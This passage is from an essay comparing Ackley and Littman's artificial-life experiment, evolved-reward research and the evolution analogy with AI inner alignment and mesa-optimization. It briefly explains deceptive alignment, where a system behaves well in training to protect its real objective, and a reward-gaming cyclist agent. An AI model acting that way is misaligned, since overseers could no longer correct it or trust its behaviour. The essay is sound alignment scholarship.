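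Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement that DeepMind used in 2018 for capture-the-flag matches in the video game Quake. Each of 30 agents learned from internal rewards for events during a match, such as capturing a flag. An evolutionary process replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and altered the copies, including their internal rewards. Winning or losing gave only one bit of information per match, while the internal rewards gave feedback throughout. But an agent could earn high internal rewards and still lose, so those rewards had to be checked against match results.

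Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, cite ERL as an early combination of evolution and learning, and define what a good evolved reward would be. They call a reward aligned with evolution if maximizing it also maximizes the agent's fitness. In simplified notation, the best reward is

R* = arg max over R of 𝔼[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent's behaviour as it learns from the reward R, F is the fitness that results, and 𝔼 is the average over possible histories. The formula has a fixed answer only if the other agents don't learn. If rivals change their tactics, the best reward may change too.

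Shielding can make the definition and the formula give different results. An agent that fully maximized a positive carnivore weight would walk up to carnivores and die, so by the definition the goal is not aligned. But if instinct keeps the agent away from carnivores all its life, its fitness is as high as it would be with a good goal, so the formula doesn't distinguish the two goals.

Evolving rewards also takes a lot of computing, because each candidate reward has to guide a lifetime of learning before it can be judged. Abrantes and colleagues skip this search and write a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple simulated worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. They note that this reward works only in simulation, because it comes from outside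 the agent.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, returned to a world with no target. Simulated creatures called Ents eat, breed and collect coins that do nothing for them. At the start, an Ent's reward is 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin, with a penalty for pain. An Ent inherits these values from its mother, along with how much reward it should expect to have collected from each source by a given age. If a mother has collected more than expected from a source, she passes on a slightly higher value for it, and if less, a lower one. Because her experience changes what her young inherit, the scheme is closer to Lamarck's theory than ERL is.

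Bailey then raised the supply of coins from 10 every ten seconds to as many as 150, enough to distract Ents from eating and breeding. Under the inheritance rule, an Ent that collects more coins than expected passes on a stronger taste for them, so any correction has to come from which Ents become mothers. Ents that happen to ignore coins have more time to eat and breed, and they pass on a lower value for coins. Ordinary selection would have had little variation in behaviour to act on, because all Ents share one trained behaviour and an Ent's own values barely affect what it does. Bailey reports that the population gave up the harmful habit and also responded appropriately to items it had never encountered.

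### Inner optimization

The programmers in all these projects meant to build learners with rewards of their own. Alignment researchers worry that training might produce something similar unintentionally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call it mesa-optimization when one optimizer, such as a training process, produces another optimizer. The training process has a base objective, and the system it produces has a mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective.

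Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Good behaviour also doesn't show which objective an optimizer has. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will behave alike until they have to choose between a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned optimizer's objective (the mesa-objective) match the objective used to train it (the base objective), while outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

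In human evolution, selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who pursue other things and may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this mismatch as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such mismatches can happen.

The paper's 35 references do not include Ackley and Littman, though AL would have made a useful second example. Branwen's essay draws on companies, living bodies, AI systems and pain. Online discussions of alignment do cite the 1991 paper to illustrate how selection shapes an animal's rewards to favor the spread of its genes, but such citations seem to be rare. The parallel between AL and learned objectives is therefore mostly an interpretation of the experiment, and little evidence suggests that the experiment influenced the theory.

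### How far the parallel goes

| In AI training | In AL |
|---|---|
| The training process | Mutation and selection |
| The base objective | Nothing written down; agents either leave descendants or don't |
| The learned objective | The score from the evaluation network |
| Inner optimization | Learning during life |
| Good behaviour despite a wrong objective | Shielding |

Shielding resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, in which a flaw or limitation makes a system behave well despite its objective. In AL the limitation is the strength of habit, and a better learner with the same bad goal would get itself killed. Speeding up learning in a copy of the late population could test this. If their goals had become harmful, the agents should die sooner.

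Deceptive alignment, a case that particularly worries Hubinger and colleagues, requires a system to understand its training well enough to behave well on purpose, so that training doesn't change its real objective. AL's agents know nothing about selection and have no such strategy; their good habits and bad goals are simply in different networks.

Ackley and Littman also gave every agent an objective and a rule for learning from it, and selection only had to find the weights. So AL can't show whether ordinary training would produce an inner optimizer that nobody had designed. It is more useful for studying what objective such a system might end up with. Because the evaluation network is separate, a researcher can read an agent's objective from its weights and see, for example, whether the one for carnivores is positive. A large AI model has no part labelled as its objective, so if training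 gave it an objective, researchers would first have to find it.

AL's agents also don't plan. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, so an agent together with its learning rule roughly fits their definition. But the agent chooses each move by habit and uses its goals only afterwards, to reward or punish what it did. If it used its goals to choose moves, an agent with a positive carnivore weight would head for the first carnivore it saw, and selection would quickly remove the bad goal. Shielding as it occurred in AL depends on this separation between goals and actions. A planner with a wrong objective would need some other reason to behave well, such as a training world in which every door is red.

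The agents also do not strictly maximize their scores. Suppose an agent walks in a loop that raises its score by 0.1 on each of three steps and lowers it by 0.3 on the fourth. The changes sum to zero, but CRBP uses only their sign, so each lap brings three rewards and one punishment. Branwen mentions a simulated cyclist with a similar flaw in its reward. It was rewarded for approaching a target and not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the target.

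The parallel is also limited because AL has no written objective. AI developers choose a base objective and may choose badly. That mistake wasn't possible in AL, because nobody wanted the agents to do anything in particular. The experiment therefore bears only on inner alignment, and even there a "wrong" goal has to mean one that would reduce the agent's chances of leaving descendants if the agent acted on it.

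### Selection and gradient descent

Most AI training uses gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Selection gives much cruder feedback. Branwen compares it to running a business in which the only feedback on all the company's decisions is whether it goes bankrupt. In one comparison he cites, reinforcement learning with gradients needed a tenth to a third as much experience as an evolutionary method.

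This difference affects shielding. In AL, mutation degrades goals that no longer affect behaviour. Gradient descent has no such steady source of random changes. If a weight has no effect on the error, its gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged, though other parts of the training method might change it. A learned objective that no longer affected behaviour would therefore probably decay less readily than one in AL.

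But gradient descent would not correct a bad goal either if the model already behaved correctly on every training example, because its error would not show that the goal was wrong. A bad goal may not arise in AI training the way it does in AL, but it can persist for the same reason.

Branwen argues that a slow but accurate outer process can act as a backstop for a fast inner one. If the inner learner goes wrong, the outer process eventually changes or removes it. AL shows a limit to this, because selection can correct only those goals that affect survival and reproduction. Once agents avoided carnivores by instinct, selection no longer corrected their carnivore goal. Branwen expects something similar when an outer process stops working altogether, just as harmful mutations build up in a species when selection no longer removes them.

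### The dispute over evolution as evidence

Few people donate eggs or sperm, although doing so could spread their genes. But such mismatches between human goals and genetic success don't show that a similar mismatch is inevitable, or even likely, in AI. People disagree about how much the human case helps in estimating that likelihood.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that AI training is too different from evolution for the comparison to work. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. Pope points out that developers get the most capability from a given amount of computing by training one large model, whereas evolution in effect spreads the computing over millions of tiny models with slightly different designs and training processes. Developers may first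 use small models to tune the process, but most of the learning happens in the large one. On this view AL is a poor guide to modern AI, since it consists of many small learners that have slightly different goals and each learn very little.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* separates an outer algorithm, which searches for designs, from the inner algorithm it produces. The evolution analogy holds only if the outer algorithm designs most of the inner one. Automated searches that adjust a learning rate or the number of layers do not meet this condition, because people have designed the rest. AL does not meet it either, since Ackley and Littman designed the networks and the learning rule. But selection in AL determined what the agents learned to pursue, which is the part of the design that matters most for inner alignment.

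*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* defends the analogy using culture. Reproductive fitness has always limited culture, since a group that has no children must recruit or disappear. Monastic communities, for example, stayed small. But this limit has not aligned culture with fitness, and it worked better when culture changed slowly. Now that culture changes quickly compared with a human lifetime, many more people live in cultures that are bad at reproduction.

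In that argument, the inner process escapes the outer one's control because it moves faster. AL's agents also learned much faster than selection could act, but speed alone does not explain why their carnivore goal decayed. Selection had plenty of time to keep that goal correct, and stopped doing so only when instinct had made the goal unnecessary.
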